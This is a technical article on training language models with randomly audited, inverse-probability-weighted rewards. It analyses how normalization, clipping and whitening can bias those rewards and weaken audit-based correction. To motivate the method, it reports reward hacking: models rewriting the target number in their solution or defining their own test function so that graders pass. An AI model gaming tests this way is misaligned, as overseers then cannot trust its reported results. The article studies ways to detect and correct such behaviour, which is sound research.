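# How practical reinforcement learning procedures bias rewards that are unbiased in expectation

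## The case for rewarding a random sample of checked outputs

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers use this method to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. The rewards usually come from cheap automatic checks, such as running tests on generated code or using a second model to predict which answers people would prefer.

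Models can learn to fool quick checks, a behavior called reward hacking. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two training environments where this happens. In an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown-Code, the model rewrites the target number in its own solution file so that the test passes. In LeetCode programming problems, it defines its own testing function, which the grader then runs. A better check usually exists, such as the full test suite or a careful reading by a specialist, but it takes too much computation or specialist time to use on every output.

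A trainer in this position can have an expert check a few outputs at random and give each verdict more weight. If the expert checks one output in a hundred, each verdict counts a hundred times as much. The average reward is then the same as if the expert had checked everything, for a hundredth of the work. Each check is an audit, and the chance that a given output is audited is its audit probability, p. The spot-checked reward is the expert's reward divided by p if the output is audited, and zero otherwise. This makes it an unbiased estimate of the expert's reward, meaning that the two are equal on average.

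### Policies, rewards and gradients

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs. For a language model with adjustable parameters θ, write π(y) for the probability that the model answers a given prompt with output y, and r(y) for the reward of that output. Training tries to raise the expected reward J, the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible outputs. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises J most steeply. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ,

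∇J = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y) ],

where E is an average over outputs that the policy itself produces. The term ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes output y more likely. A program can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling some outputs, multiplying each one's direction by its reward, and averaging. A positive reward pushes the policy toward an output and a negative reward pushes it away.

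Modern training programs put more steps around this recipe. A typical loop runs as follows:

1. Sample: the current policy writes one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score: automatic checks, reward models or experts give every output a reward.
3. Normalize: the program shifts or rescales the rewards so that they fall in a standard range.
4. Compute advantages: the program subtracts a baseline, a reference value such as the average reward for that prompt, so that each output counts as better or worse than expected.
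5. Clip: the program caps the influence of an output whose probability has moved far from its value at sampling time.
6. Take an optimizer step: an algorithm, commonly AdamW, turns the gradient into a change in the parameters.

Some methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), merge steps. GRPO, which Li and colleagues study, samples a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and commonly divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

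### The argument and its proof

The argument assumes that the trainer chooses each output's audit probability, p, and always sets it above zero. Because the trainer already knows p, nobody has to estimate it.

The random draw that decides whether an output is checked must also take place after the policy has produced the output, and it must not depend on the verdict the expert would give. The probability p of being checked can still differ between outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards, gives a scheme that audits only the responses an automatic verifier has accepted. It audits each response with its own known probability and weights every hack it finds by the inverse of that probability. An expert who picked out whatever looked suspicious and then recorded p = 0.01 for all of it would violate the premise.

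An audited output receives a recorded reward of r/p, where r is the reward the audit assigns and p is the probability of an audit. An unaudited output receives zero, whatever its quality. Dividing by p raises the audited rewards enough to offset these zeros, so the expected recorded reward is still r.

The last premise is that the policy gradient is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the gradient, and if the reward is the sum of two parts, the gradient is the sum of the gradients for each part.

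The proof takes two lines. Let A equal 1 if an audit takes place and 0 if not, so that the recorded reward is A·r/p. For a fixed output y,

E[ A·r/p | y ] = p · (r/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = r.

With the output fixed, ∇log π(y) is a constant, so it comes outside the average over audits:

E[ (A·r/p) · ∇log π(y) ] = E[ r · ∇log π(y) ] = ∇J.

The audit probability cancels, so the result holds for one audit in two outputs and for one in a million. It also extends to batches, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the audits are not independent. Li and colleagues prove a version for groups of outputs with the group mean subtracted. In their setting, the audit scheme affects the expected gradient only through the product of each hack's audit probability and the correction it receives when caught. Auditing whole groups together therefore gives the same expected gradient as scattering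 the same number of audits across groups, as long as the correction and each output's audit probability stay the same.

### A shortcut and an honest answer

Trainers can use the spot-checked reward alone (the audit-only case) or add it to a dense reward, an automatic score that every output receives (the mixed case). If the dense reward is d and the expert's verdict is v, the recorded reward in the mixed case is d + A·v/p, which averages d + v.

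In one example, a policy can answer a prompt with a shortcut, which earns an automatic score of 1, or with careful work, which earns 0.5. An expert who audits the answer assigns −2 to a shortcut and 0 to careful work. The audit probability is 0.01, so the recorded penalty for an audited shortcut is −2/0.01 = −200.

| Output | Automatic score | Expert's verdict | Reward if audited | Reward if not audited | Average reward |
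|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | −2 | −199 | 1 | −1 |
| Careful work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true values are therefore −1 for the shortcut and 0.5 for careful work, which reverses the automatic score's ranking. In the audit-only case, which leaves out the automatic score, a shortcut receives −200 one time in a hundred and zero otherwise, for an average of −2. Careful work always receives zero.

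The gradient can be checked by hand. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, which raises the probability of the shortcut through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, and currently takes the shortcut half the time. At that point ∇log π is +0.5 for the shortcut and −0.5 for careful work. With the automatic score alone, the expected gradient is

0.5 · (1 · 0.5) + 0.5 · (0.5 · −0.5) = +0.125,

and training moves toward the shortcut. With an expert auditing every output it is

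0.5 · (−1 · 0.5) + 0.5 · (0.5 · −0.5) = −0.375,

and training moves away. With audits of one output in a hundred, the sum has three terms, for audited shortcuts, unaudited shortcuts and careful work:

0.005 · (−99.5) + 0.495 · (0.5) + 0.5 · (−0.25) = −0.375.

The average is exactly right, but the entire correction comes from the 1% of shortcuts that the expert audits. The other 99% still push the policy toward more shortcuts, just as hard as they would with no expert. A batch with a hundred shortcuts has a 37% chance of containing no audited shortcut, and therefore no correction.

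Real experiments usually use less extreme numbers. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues give 1.2 to an output that passes the initial test and want a hack to receive −0.8 on average. They audit 28% of passing outputs, so a caught hack receives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

Small failures of the premises bias the average penalty. If the real audit probability is 0.02 but the trainer divides by 0.01, the average penalty is −4 instead of −2. If the expert overlooks one shortcut in five and gives it 0, the average penalty is −1.6 and the shortcut is worth −0.6. Random sampling can't correct the expert's mistakes, because it recovers the average of the expert's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

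### Deterrence and survey sampling

The division by p has two separate origins, the older of which is the theory of punishment. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, set out rules for legislators in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of a book published in 1789. Under the seventh rule, a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Bentham reasoned that the profit of an offence is usually certain and immediate while the punishment is neither, and that a legislator can make up the difference only by increasing the size of the punishment. A footnote extends the rules, with little change, to rewards.

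Bentham's rule sets a minimum, that the expected punishment must outweigh the profit. Another of his rules forbids any punishment beyond what the purpose needs. In the shortcut example the profit is 0.5, the margin by which the shortcut beats careful work on the automatic score. With audits at 1%, any recorded penalty above 50 makes careful work the better choice on average. A penalty of 200 meets a stricter requirement, that the average match what the expert would have assigned to every output.

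In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders quotes the seventh rule and applies it to AI. His proposal responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's problem of how to reward a system whose misconduct the overseer may be unable to see in its output. In one example, a system writes critical essays using a library too large for the overseer to search. The overseer compares each essay with a few randomly chosen books. If it finds copying, it gives a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of finding it, which makes the expected reward for knowingly plagiarizing negative however small that chance is.

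Saunders names two weak points in the scheme. First, the chance of detection depends on what the system copied, so the overseer has to estimate it, and Saunders suggests using a lower bound. Second, the scheme assumes that the system correctly models how its rewards work, since a threat deters only a system that takes it into account. Selecting outputs to check at random avoids the estimation problem because the trainer sets the probability of selection. Policy-gradient training also does not require the system to model its rewards, because the gradient averages the recorded rewards whether or not the model represents the chance of an audit.

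The second point comes from survey sampling, the method's other origin. If a statistician draws a household with probability one in a hundred, that household counts as a hundred in the estimated total. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the technique, known as inverse propensity scoring, to statistical work including a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, and cites its use in reinforcement learning from 2000. *Taming the Monster* (2014) applies it to contextual bandits, problems in which a program picks one action at a time and sees only that action's reward. The program records r/p, the reward divided by the probability of picking that action, for the chosen action and zero for all the others. This is the same formula as for audits, with the choice of action replacing the random choice of which outputs to check.

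In 2016, Christiano wrote about the sampling problem in AI oversight as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the learner sees its reward on only a fraction of its episodes, perhaps chosen at random, but its performance on all of them counts. The simplest method is to learn from the labelled episodes and ignore the rest. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) studies this method on data from an earlier policy and finds that the gradient is unbiased but inefficient and noisy. The mixed case wastes less data by scoring every episode with a predictor that takes little compute. On the labelled episodes, the trainer adds to that score the gap between the true reward and the prediction, divided by the labelling probability.

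The field has mostly used human feedback to train a reward model, which can then score every output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), used this approach to teach systems to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. A learned reward model removes the need for large weights, but its errors become part of the reward. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), measured the effect of these errors in small language models, using a stronger pair of reward models as the standard of quality. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in the learned reward was not matched by a gain in the stronger measure. Audits with inverse weights are attractive because they avoid this error on average, provided that the expert is reliable.

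### Random review as a proposal

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines deterrence and sampling in one protocol. A solver model submits an answer, and a cheap screening model either flags it as wrong or lets it pass. Every flagged answer goes to an expensive judge, which could be a person or a structured debate between models. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability ρ. The trainer makes this random draw after the answer and the flag are final and hides the result from both models, so errors can still reach the judge even if the screening model never flags anything.

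Flagged answers are overrepresented among the judged answers, because all of them are judged and only a few of the others are. To estimate the system's overall performance, Agarwal and colleagues weight each judged answer by the inverse of its chance of being judged, so a flagged answer has a weight of 1 and an unflagged one has a weight of 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, each judged unflagged answer counts as 20. They also say that a trainer should never record an unjudged answer as verified.

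These weights enter the estimate of value, which an outer program uses to choose between reward schemes. The solver's reward is not weighted. It has one value after a bad verdict and a higher one otherwise, including when no judge has reviewed the answer. In the simplest version of the model, the judge makes no mistakes and every answer has the same chance p of review. Misconduct then leaves the solver worse off on average when p times the difference between the two rewards exceeds the benefit of misconduct. To deter misconduct, the difference must therefore exceed the benefit divided by p, which is Bentham's seventh rule as an inequality. With a benefit of 0.5 and p = 0.01, the threshold is 50, as before.

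Random review remains a proposal. Agarwal and colleagues trained a coding model and a model that tried to catch its bugs, but a program tested the submitted code, so they did not need to sample outputs for review.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns the average update over the possible random selections of outputs to audit. It does not limit how far a single update can be from that average, and small audit probabilities produce large weights, which make the updates noisy.

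Some evidence suggests that penalties with the same expected value do not train a model equally well. Economists since Gary Becker in 1968 have asked whether a rare heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one with the same expected cost, and Becker's model predicts that it does. Wang and colleagues tested this on language models by holding the expected fine constant and varying how often audits took place. Raising the audit probability from 2% to 20% improved the model's win rate, as judged by other AI models, by about 4 percentage points, while rare severe audits were barely better than no audits.

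In this design, an audit also replaces the learned reward with the better one. More frequent audits therefore correct more of the reward even before any fine, so the comparison is not quite a test of equal averages. Part of the advantage may come from these extra corrections.

The proof also covers only the raw gradient, and any later calculation that is not linear in the reward can introduce bias. In *Taming the Monster*, for example, the estimated reward of each policy is unbiased, but measuring how far the other policies fall short of the one with the highest estimate generally gives a biased answer, because that policy is not always the best one. Language-model training has several such nonlinear steps. Li and colleagues show that dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks the equality between the expected gradients. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers act later, so even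 if the expected raw gradient is correct, the average change in the parameters may not match the change under full auditing.

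## Which operations preserve an average and which do not

Each calculation that a training program applies to a reward either preserves the average or changes it. The average is safe if the calculation is linear, meaning that it multiplies the reward by a fixed number a and adds a fixed number b. For a random reward X,

E[a·X + b] = a·E[X] + b,

so the average of the results equals the result for the average. For other functions the two usually differ, and an unbiased reward comes out biased.

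### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error for functions that curve only one way. The average of f(X) is at least f(E[X]) if f is convex (its graph bends upward, like that of x²) and at most f(E[X]) if f is concave (its graph bends downward, like that of a logarithm).

Suppose an expert would give an output a verdict of 1 and audits it with probability 0.01. The spot-checked reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. The square of that average is 1, but the average of the squared rewards is 0.01 · 100² = 100. A cap that lowers every reward above 10 to 10 is concave, so it makes the average too low instead. It would leave a reward of 1 unchanged, but the average of the capped rewards is 0.01 · 10 = 0.1.

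*Sharpening Jensen's Inequality* (Liao and Berg, 2017) shows that for smooth f, the error E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) lies between two multiples of the variance of X. The multiples depend on how sharply f curves. For the square, the error equals the variance. A spot-checked reward with verdict v and audit probability p has variance v²·(1 − p)/p, which is 99 when v = 1 and p = 0.01. When p is small, halving it roughly doubles the error. A nonlinear step that does little harm when the expert audits half the outputs can therefore do a lot of harm when the expert audits one in a thousand.

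### Dividing by a number from the same data

Sums and averages are linear, but the ratio of two averages is not. Take a batch of two outputs that the expert would score 1 and 0, for a true mean of 0.5. The expert audits the first output half the time and the second always, so the outputs have weights of 2 and 1. The weighted sum of verdicts is 2 if the expert audits the first output and 0 if not. Dividing this sum by the batch size, which is always 2, gives 1 or 0 equally often, so the average equals the true mean of 0.5.

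Some programs divide by the sum of the weights instead. That sum is 3 or 1, so it also averages 2, but the result is now 2/3 or 0, which averages 1/3. The numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio is not, because the larger numerator always comes with the larger denominator.

Statisticians call this procedure self-normalization. It is biased, but *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) notes that its estimate approaches the correct value as the sample grows and that it can be more efficient than the unbiased version. The average rises from 0.33 to 0.42 with two such pairs in the batch, and to about 0.49 with ten.

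Reward normalization raises the same issue. *ResT* (2025) shows that dividing by the true standard deviation σ of the reward under the current policy only multiplies the expected gradient by 1/σ. Dividing by a standard deviation computed from the batch, as GRPO does with each group, makes each output's contribution depend on every reward in the batch, including its own.

### Safe and unsafe operations

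The table applies some common operations to the output with a verdict of 1.

| Operation | Result if the expert audits every output | Average result at p = 0.01 | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a fixed 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Subtract a fixed baseline of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cap at 10 | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| Take the sign | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Take the logarithm of 1 + reward | 0.69 | 0.05 | No |
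| Rank against an output worth 0.5 (win = 1, loss = 0) | 1 | 0.01 | No |
| Divide by the largest reward in the batch, if all others are 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No |

Taking the sign of rewards, ranking them, and dividing them by the largest reward cause the largest losses. These operations discard the size of a reward, and the correction for rare audits works only by changing that size. An audited output that ranks first gets the same rank whether it scores 100 or 1.

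### Baselines, and a harmless bias

A baseline need not be a fixed number. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition: for a given prompt, it must be independent of the output from whose reward the program subtracts it. The probabilities of all outputs sum to 1, so

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

and subtracting an independent baseline b changes the expected gradient by b times zero. The baseline can therefore depend on the rewards of other outputs, as long as the policy samples them independently. One common choice is the leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other outputs in the group.

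Many programs subtract the mean of the whole group instead, which includes the output's own reward and so breaks the condition. The damage is easy to calculate. For a group of G outputs, let m be the group mean and m′ the mean of the rewards other than r. Then m = r/G + (1 − 1/G)·m′, and so

r − m = (1 − 1/G)·(r − m′).

Each advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage times 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. This holds in every batch, not just on average, so the gradient shrinks by that factor and keeps its direction. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) computes the effect exactly for a policy with two actions. The true gradient was −0.025, and the average update was −0.0125 with groups of 2, −0.0219 with groups of 8 and −0.0246 with groups of 64.

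*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls this estimator biased, which is correct by definition. Han and Hu treat it as equivalent in practice to leave-one-out, because a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. This holds when all groups are the same size. If one prompt has 2 outputs and another has 16, the first keeps half of its gradient and the second keeps 94%, so no single learning rate corrects both. The leave-one-out baseline avoids this problem, which is why *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, uses it.

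The proof also requires the average of ∇log π to be zero. Han and Hu show that once a program clips probability ratios, even adding a constant to every reward can change the expected gradient.

### When dividing by p changes nothing

In the audit-only case with the same p for every output, the audits are already a fair sample, so dividing by p corrects nothing. It only multiplies every reward by the same number, and a program that left it out would compute p times the gradient. If p is 0.01, plain gradient ascent makes the same updates with the division and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ as it does without the division and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) notes more generally that changing the learning rate can offset any constant factor in the advantages.

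If the verdicts are also either right or wrong, scored 1 and 0, even a cap on the reward only rescales it. The spot-checked reward has only two possible values, 0 and 1/p, and any function on two points is linear because a straight line passes through both. With p = 0.01 and a cap at 10, a right answer averages 0.1 instead of 1 and a wrong answer still averages 0. The gradient is a tenth of its proper size and points the same way. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group standard deviation likewise changes the size of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction.

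For a cap to do worse than this, the pipeline needs some further difference between outputs. A dense reward supplies one. In the earlier example of the shortcut and careful work, an audited shortcut receives −199 and an unaudited one receives 1. If the program raises every reward below −10 to −10, the shortcut averages

0.01 · (−10) + 0.99 · 1 = 0.89,

which beats the 0.5 for careful work. The expected gradient becomes +0.0975, where full auditing gives −0.375, and training now favors the shortcut.

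A cap can have the same effect without any dense reward if verdicts vary in size. Suppose a routine solution always earns 1, while an ambitious one earns 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If 1% of solutions are audited and their rewards are multiplied by 100 to compensate, rewards of 1 and 5 are recorded as 100 and 500. Capping recorded rewards at 100 leaves the routine solution's average at 1 but cuts the ambitious one's to 0.3.

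When audit probabilities are unequal, capping the rewards can reverse the order of their averages, even if verdicts are only right or wrong. Suppose the expert audits long answers with probability 0.1 and short ones with probability 0.01, and that long answers are right half the time and short ones always. The spot-checked rewards then average 0.5 for long answers and 1 for short ones. A cap at 10 leaves the long answers' average at 0.5 but reduces the short ones' to 0.1. Leaving out the division by p would also reverse the order, with averages of 0.05 and 0.01, so the weights are needed here.

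### Batches without an audit

If each output is audited independently with probability p, a batch of B outputs contains no audited outputs with probability (1 − p)^B. For p = 0.001 and B = 512, this is 0.999^512, or about 60%. Another 31% of batches contain exactly one audited output. To get the share of batches with no audited outputs below 1%, the trainer would need about 4,600 outputs per batch.

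A batch with no audits produces no update in the audit-only case and an uncorrected update toward the dense reward in the mixed case, as in the shortcut example. With a linear update rule, the rare batches with audits make up for this because the total change over many steps is the sum of the individual gradients. One large correction cancels the many small errors before it, as long as the policy changes little in the meantime.

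With a nonlinear rule, the average update over many steps approaches the mean of the transformed gradients, so taking more steps does not remove the bias. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives an example for a rule that uses only the sign of the gradient. The gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its mean is +4.1. Over a hundred steps, the gradients sum to about 410, but their signs sum to about −80. Rare audits in the mixed case also produce many small gradients in one direction and a few large ones in the other.

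Bernstein and colleagues prove that the sign rule converges if the noise is symmetric around a single peak, and they found that the noise had roughly that shape when they trained an image classifier with batches of 128. The assumption fails when audits are rare, because the batches with an audit form a second peak far from the first.

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock et al., 2019) attributes the failure to the information that the sign discards. In one of its examples, the gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Plain gradient descent improves the objective on average, but the sign rule makes it worse at any fixed step size. If the program stores the difference between the intended and actual steps and adds it to the next step, training converges at about the same rate as plain gradient descent. The large corrections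 eventually take full effect because the program carries forward whatever the sign left out.

Larger batches reduce the bias from a nonlinear step only if that step comes after the averaging. Taking the sign of the batch gradient becomes less biased as the batch grows, because the batch gradient gets closer to its mean. A cap on each output's reward acts before any averaging, so batch size does not change its bias.

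### Three kinds of failure

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split each update into the true gradient, a bias, and noise that averages to zero. The bias is the update bias, the difference between the average update and the one that full auditing would justify. It can give the average update the wrong size or the wrong direction, and these two errors have different remedies.

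If only the size of the average update is wrong, the update is a positive multiple of the true gradient, and changing the learning rate corrects it. This happens when the group mean subtracted from an output's reward includes that reward. Ajalloeian and Stich prove more generally that training can still reach a point where the true gradient is zero if the bias never exceeds a fixed fraction, less than one, of the true gradient's size, though it may take longer. But errors of size that differ between prompts can combine into an error of direction. If the gradients for easy prompts shrink by half and those for hard prompts by nine tenths, their sum gives too much weight to the easy prompts.

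Changing the learning rate cannot correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction. A bias that remains as the true gradient approaches zero generally leaves training some distance from the best solution, and a smaller learning rate does not reduce that distance. Bias can even reverse the direction of training. In one of Ajalloeian and Stich's examples, the true slope is 1 and the bias is −2, so the program uses a slope of −1 and keeps moving away from the minimum.

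An update can also be right on average but too noisy to be useful. If the correct verdict for every output is 1 and p is 0.001, the average spot-checked reward in a batch of 512 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 requires averaging over about 100,000 outputs, or 195 batches. Smaller steps slow training, but they also help by spreading the average over more batches. In Ajalloeian and Stich's bounds, the error due to noise shrinks in proportion to the step size.

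In a test environment where full auditing is practical, a trainer can tell these failures apart by freezing the policy, computing many updates with fresh samples and audits, and comparing the average update with the gradient under full auditing. Watching the reward during training is less informative, because all three failures can look the same there, with the policy failing to improve.

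## Normalizing and clipping the reward

The size of a policy-gradient update is proportional to the size of the rewards. A learning rate that works well for rewards near 1 is far too high for rewards near 100, so most training programs adjust the rewards or advantages before using them. Some whiten each batch, some divide by a running standard deviation, and some clip values to a fixed range. These adjustments suit rewards of roughly similar size, but spot-checked rewards are mostly zero, or a modest dense reward, with an occasional value hundreds of times larger.

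### Whitening a batch

To whiten a batch, the program subtracts the batch's mean m from every value and divides by the batch's standard deviation s:

w = (r − m) / (s + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes m and s afresh for each batch and keeps neither of them afterwards.

*REINFORCE++* (2025) whitens the advantages, usually over 1,024 or more outputs at once. In verl, a library for training language models, at least three of the built-in methods for computing advantages end by whitening them, and their code has no option to turn this off. One of these methods also trains a value network, which predicts rewards. verl computes that network's targets before whitening, so they keep their original scale. Other libraries give users more choice. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which implements the common algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO),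 leaves reward whitening off by default. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists an option that still subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean does little harm, since it only shrinks the gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/B for a batch of B outputs. The division is more serious. Suppose that the expert audits exactly one output in the batch, in the audit-only case, and gives it a positive verdict v. Its reward is v/p and all the others are zero, so m = v/(pB) and s = (v/p)·√(B − 1)/B. Leaving out ε, the whitened reward of the audited output is

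w = √(B − 1).

Both v and p cancel, so in a batch of 512 the result is 22.6 whether the verdict is 1 or 5, and whether the expert audits one output in a hundred or one in a thousand. If k outputs receive the same positive verdict, each gets √((B − k)/k), and together they get √(k(B − k)). Four audited outputs therefore have a combined weight of 45.1, which is about twice the weight of one output when it should be four times.

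Dividing by s changes only the step size if s is constant across batches. *REINFORCE++* defends whitening by arguing that m and s become stable constants in a large batch, but when audits are rare, s depends mostly on how many happen to fall in the batch. In the shortcut example, the reward is 1 for an unaudited shortcut, −199 for an audited one and 0.5 for careful work. If half the outputs are shortcuts and none has been audited, s is 0.25, and the division quadruples the mistaken push toward the shortcut. A single penalty in a batch of 512 raises s to 8.8, so the division weakens the correction.

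The table gives the average gradient after whitening, for batches in which exactly half the outputs are shortcuts and p = 0.01. A positive number means training moves toward the shortcut.

| Outputs in the batch | Batches without a penalty | Average gradient after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 85% | +0.41 |
| 512 | 8% | +0.014 |
| 1,024 | 0.6% | −0.022 |

Without whitening, the average is −0.375 at every batch size. With whitening, even batches of 512 train the policy toward shortcuts, because the few batches without a penalty have such a small s that they outweigh all the others. Batches of 1,024 train the policy away from shortcuts. If the expert audited one output in a thousand, the batch would have to be roughly ten times larger to contain as many audits.

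### Dividing by a running standard deviation

A program can avoid these jumps by computing the standard deviation over all the data so far. To do this, Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning environments, stores a mean, a variance and a count of values. The variance starts at 1 and the count at almost zero, so the first data quickly replace the starting values.

Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, does the same in a component called VecNormalize, which sits between the environment and the learning algorithm. At every step, VecNormalize adds the reward to a running total in which older rewards gradually lose weight. It updates the variance of that total and divides the reward by the square root of the variance, without subtracting a mean. If each episode consists of one output and one reward, the total equals the reward. A trainer can freeze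 the statistics or save them for a later run.

A running scale that changes slowly is nearly harmless by itself. After 100,000 outputs, the next batch hardly changes the variance, so the program divides audited and unaudited rewards by almost the same number. In the shortcut example, the standard deviation settles at about 14. The shortcut's average reward of −1 becomes −0.071 and careful work's 0.5 becomes 0.035, so their order and proportions stay the same. Plain gradient ascent would make the same updates with the original rewards and a learning rate about 14 times lower.

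The start of training is less safe. Until the first penalty arrives, the standard deviation is about 0.25, so each unit of reward counts about 56 times as much as it will later, and all of these updates favor the shortcut. If half the outputs take the shortcut, the first penalty arrives after about 200 outputs on average when p = 0.01, which is soon enough to limit the damage, but after about 20,000 when p = 0.0001. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scaling is wrong when the component is new or the policy has changed recently.

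The first penalty also raises the scale that the program divides it by. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) proves that if a program updates its running statistics before normalizing, the newest value's normalized size can't exceed √((1 − β)/β), where β is that value's weight in the statistics. When all values so far have equal weight, β is 1/t for value number t, and the limit is √(t − 1). A first penalty at output 200 therefore has a normalized size of at most 14.1, however severe it is. Whitening a batch of 200 has the same limit, because the running statistics at output 200 cover the same 200 rewards.

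*DCPO* (Yang, Dou et al., 2025) also keeps running statistics, but separately for each prompt, because advantages standardized within a single step fluctuate and sometimes change sign. It computes two blends of the single-step and long-run advantages and uses the one with the smaller absolute value. This steadies training, but it is nonlinear and tends to shrink the unusual values that a spot-checked reward depends on.

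### Cutting rewards off at a fixed bound

Clipping rewards to a fixed bound requires no statistics. The trainer chooses a number c before training, and the program replaces every reward above c with c and every reward below −c with −c. The practice became well known through DQN, a 2015 agent that learned many Atari games with the same training settings and clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600, but the agent received 1 for either. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that clipping changes the objective. If every reward is larger than the bound, training maximizes how often rewards arrive rather than their total.

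Some language-model training still clips rewards by default. OpenRLHF, for example, limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10 before it computes advantages. In the shortcut example, the same bound raised the shortcut's average reward to 0.89, above careful work's 0.5.

For a general bound c of at least 1, the shortcut averages (1 − p) − p·c. This falls below 0.5 only if

c > 0.5/p − 1,

which is 49 at p = 0.01. The order stays reversed until the bound exceeds 49. That matches the deterrence threshold from Bentham's rule, since a penalty of 50 takes the shortcut's score from 1 to −49. At p = 0.001 the bound would have to exceed 499.

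A bound between 49 and 199 ranks this pair correctly but still overstates the shortcut's value. With c = 100, the shortcut averages −0.01 instead of −1. Suppose the policy can also admit that it has no solution, an answer with a true value of −0.5. The clipped reward ranks this answer below the shortcut, although full auditing would rank it above.

### A running scale with a bound after it

VecNormalize also clips the reward after dividing it, by default at 10. Gymnasium's version does not clip the reward. Because VecNormalize clips after normalizing, the default limit on the original reward is ten times the current standard deviation, and it changes as the standard deviation does.

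In the audit-only case, suppose that every verdict is 1. The spot-checked reward is 1/p with probability p and has a standard deviation of √((1 − p)/p). After division, an audited reward is

1/√(p(1 − p)),

or about 1/√p when p is small. This is 4.6 at p = 0.05, 10.05 at p = 0.01 and 31.6 at p = 0.001. A bound of 10 therefore starts to act near p = 0.01 and removes two thirds of the reward at p = 0.001. It acts sooner if most outputs are wrong and receive 0. With one right answer in ten, normalized rewards already reach 10 when the expert audits a tenth of the outputs.

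When verdicts are only 0 or 1 and p is the same for every output, this loss only changes the step size. It does more harm when verdicts differ in size. In the earlier example, a routine solution always earns 1 and an ambitious one earns 5 with probability 0.3, for an average of 1.5. If the policy chooses each half the time and p = 0.01, the running standard deviation is about 20.6 and the bound is 206 in the original units. The routine solution's audited reward of 100 is unchanged, but the ambitious one's 500 is clipped to 206, which lowers its average to 0.62. Training now favors the routine solution. As the policy shifts toward it, large rewards become rarer, the standard deviation falls toward 10, and the bound tightens to about 100, which lowers the ambitious solution's average to about 0.3.

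In the shortcut example, once the standard deviation settles at about 14, the bound is about 141 in the original units. The shortcut then averages −0.42, so the ranking is still correct, although clipping has weakened the penalty. The bound is tighter earlier in training. A program that divided the first penalty by the old standard deviation of 0.25 would get −796, and clipping that to −10 would leave a penalty of only −2.5 in the original units.

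VecNormalize clips less of the penalty because it updates its statistics before normalizing. A first penalty at output 200 becomes −14.1, and clipping leaves 71% of it. But if the trainer starts the audits only after 10,000 outputs have entered the statistics, the first penalty raises the standard deviation to just 2. Its normalized value is −99, and clipping removes nine tenths of it. If a penalty then arrives every 200 outputs, the bound doesn't exceed 49 in the original units until the seventh penalty. The earliest penalties therefore lose the most, when a policy trained only on the automatic score may be taking many shortcuts.

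### What experiments have found

Recent experiments with language models show that when rewards are added together, their scales can determine the outcome of training. *FLOORA* (2026) trained a model for architectural design with a reward that combined an unbounded learned score with automatic checks scored from 0 to 1. Without normalization, the learned score rose to 28.7, while geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and varied widely between runs. Moderate normalization gave the best compromise, and stronger normalization made the checked properties worse.

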